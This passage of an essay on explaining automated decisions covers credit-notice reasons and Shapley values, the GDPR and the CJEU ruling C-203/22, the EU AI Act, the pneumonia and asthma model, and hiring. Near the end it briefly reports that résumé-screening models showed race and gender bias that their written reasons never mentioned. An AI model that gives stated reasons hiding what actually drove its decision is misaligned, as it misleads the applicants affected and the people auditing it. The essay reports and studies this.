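Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the purpose of a notice justifies each step. They conclude that the reference should be close to the cut-off, because the notice must explain why the lender refused the applicant when it approved others. One of the regulation's methods uses people who only just passed, who also show an applicant what would have been good enough. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every column.

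This restriction is sensible, but it can leave more than one reference to choose from. In the first table, three of the approved applicants have a score of −1, the closest to the cut-off that an approved applicant can get in this model. Using one as the reference splits the credit equally between debt and the missed payment, using another assigns it all to the missed payment, and using the third assigns it all to debt. A lender could average over these references, or fix one in advance for all applicants so that it can't pick a convenient one for each case.

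Dividing joint effects causes a different problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent inquiries from other lenders add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
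| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, but improving either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the utilization figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The effect on the decision can be just as large. The applicant's log-odds are 9.5 above the reference. Suppose the bank refuses anyone more than 6 above it. Correcting the utilization figure would lower the applicant to 5.5, and the bank would approve them. Removing the late payments would leave 6.5 and removing the inquiries would leave 7, so removing either of the stated reasons alone would not change the decision.

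Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone would fix this example, but when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, this method scores both zero, as occlusion does. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. In their example, the bank could name all four factors, which is a reasonable number under the official interpretation. With dozens of factors, it would still have to choose which to name, and it could usefully add a list of the single corrections that would have led to approval.

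### Europe and Colorado

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, restricts decisions that computers make alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes to her personal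 data would have changed the result.

That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The loan applicant would learn that the model would have approved them without the missed payment, which an American notice doesn't have to include. But a company can also choose which changes to mention. It could describe the effect of paying off a debt and leave out the effect of a different postcode.

The ruling partly addresses this by requiring a company that claims its method is a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. But Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so companies and applicants may disagree about whether an employee who approved the computer's recommendation really made a decision.

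Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. It gives those seriously affected a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, applicants probably can't make much use of it before then.

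A 2024 law in the US state of Colorado would have extended the idea of an adverse action notice beyond credit. Companies that used AI to make important decisions about jobs, housing, insurance or loans would have had to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, and to let people correct their data and appeal. The legislature later delayed the law. In September 2026, the law firm Ballard Spahr reported that the state had published draft regulations on automated decision-making technology, so the final duties may differ from those in the law.

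### Is tested accuracy enough?

Some researchers doubt that explanations are the right requirement for medical models. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had evidence that it helped patients. He argues that trust in a model should likewise rest on careful testing of its accuracy, because explanations based on incomplete medical theories can be wrong.

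Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods can't reliably show whether an individual prediction is sound, and that doctors may read their own assumptions into an explanation. They recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals.

This is a strong objection when the patient and the hospital want the same outcome. Most patients would sensibly prefer an accurate diagnosis without reasons to a less accurate one with convincing reasons. But accuracy is measured across a group. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and a lender wrongly refuses 20 of them because a credit agency mixed up their files. The model could still be right 98% of the time, and those 20 people couldn't learn from any accuracy figure what to correct. Ghassemi and colleagues'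 doubts about explanations are well founded, but they are a reason to test explanations rather than to test only the model's accuracy.

Accuracy tests can also have the same fault as the training data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the best-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks did best, scoring 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived.

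Another model, trained on the same data, consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped more of them survive. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they judged it too dangerous to use and chose logistic regression instead.

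Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but a hospital gives them intensive care and only 5% die. A model that predicts 5% is accurate on past patients, including any the researchers held back for testing. If the hospital then sends asthma patients home because of this prediction, their risk rises to 20% or more. Testing the model at a second hospital that also treats asthma patients intensively wouldn't reveal the danger. A trial in which the model's predictions determined treatment could reveal it, but only by exposing patients to it.

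Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, with added terms for some pairs of features, on 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its curves showed the asthma pattern, and experts could remove or correct it. The model was at least as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with, which makes this one of the best examples for Rudin's argument. Not every post-hoc explanation would necessarily have worked as well. A faithful attribution would have listed asthma as lowering the risk, and a doctor would probably have objected, but a merely plausible one might have mentioned only age and blood pressure.

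Under United States law, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device, provided that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart traces. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language.

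A general description of a model may not expose a problem like the asthma rule. A developer could accurately state that its model used records from 14,000 patients and scored 0.86, and the doctor would still not know why the model called this patient low-risk. To review the basis of a recommendation, the doctor needs to see which facts about the patient affected it and in which direction. The legal rule also concerns the regulation of software, so it doesn't give patients a right to an explanation.

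### What a rejected job applicant can learn

Employers in the United States have no general duty like the one in Regulation B. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only creditors. However, according to the Federal Register text of Circular 2023-03, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to employers who act on a consumer report, such as a background check from an outside company.

An applicant rejected because of such a report can learn which company supplied it, get a copy and dispute mistakes, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else. But the employer doesn't have to explain why the report led to the rejection. The CFPB addressed background dossiers and algorithmic hiring scores in Circular 2024-06, which it withdrew on the same day as the two circulars on credit. If the employer runs its own model on the applicant's résumé, the Fair Credit Reporting Act usually doesn't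 apply.

Counterfactuals are less useful in hiring too, because candidates compete with each other. Suppose an employer interviews the two candidates with the highest scores, and the best three score 9, 8 and 7. If another year of experience added 1.5 points, it would have got the third candidate an interview. But it wouldn't be enough the following month if two new candidates scored 9 and 10. An employer could instead tell candidates how the model scored their experience and qualifications, which would at least let them correct a misread résumé.

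Individual explanations are especially poor at revealing discrimination. In the résumé experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the bias appeared only when the researchers changed the names and compared many decisions, while the models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender. A rejected candidate sees only one decision and can't make that comparison. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. These audits can reveal differences between groups but don't explain why an employer rejected a particular candidate.

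To answer that question, someone would have to rerun the candidate's application with a different name, or without the detail the candidate suspects. The employer can do this, and so can a regulator or court with access to the model. But they can only test the original decision if the employer has kept the résumé, the instructions it gave the model and the exact version of the model it used.
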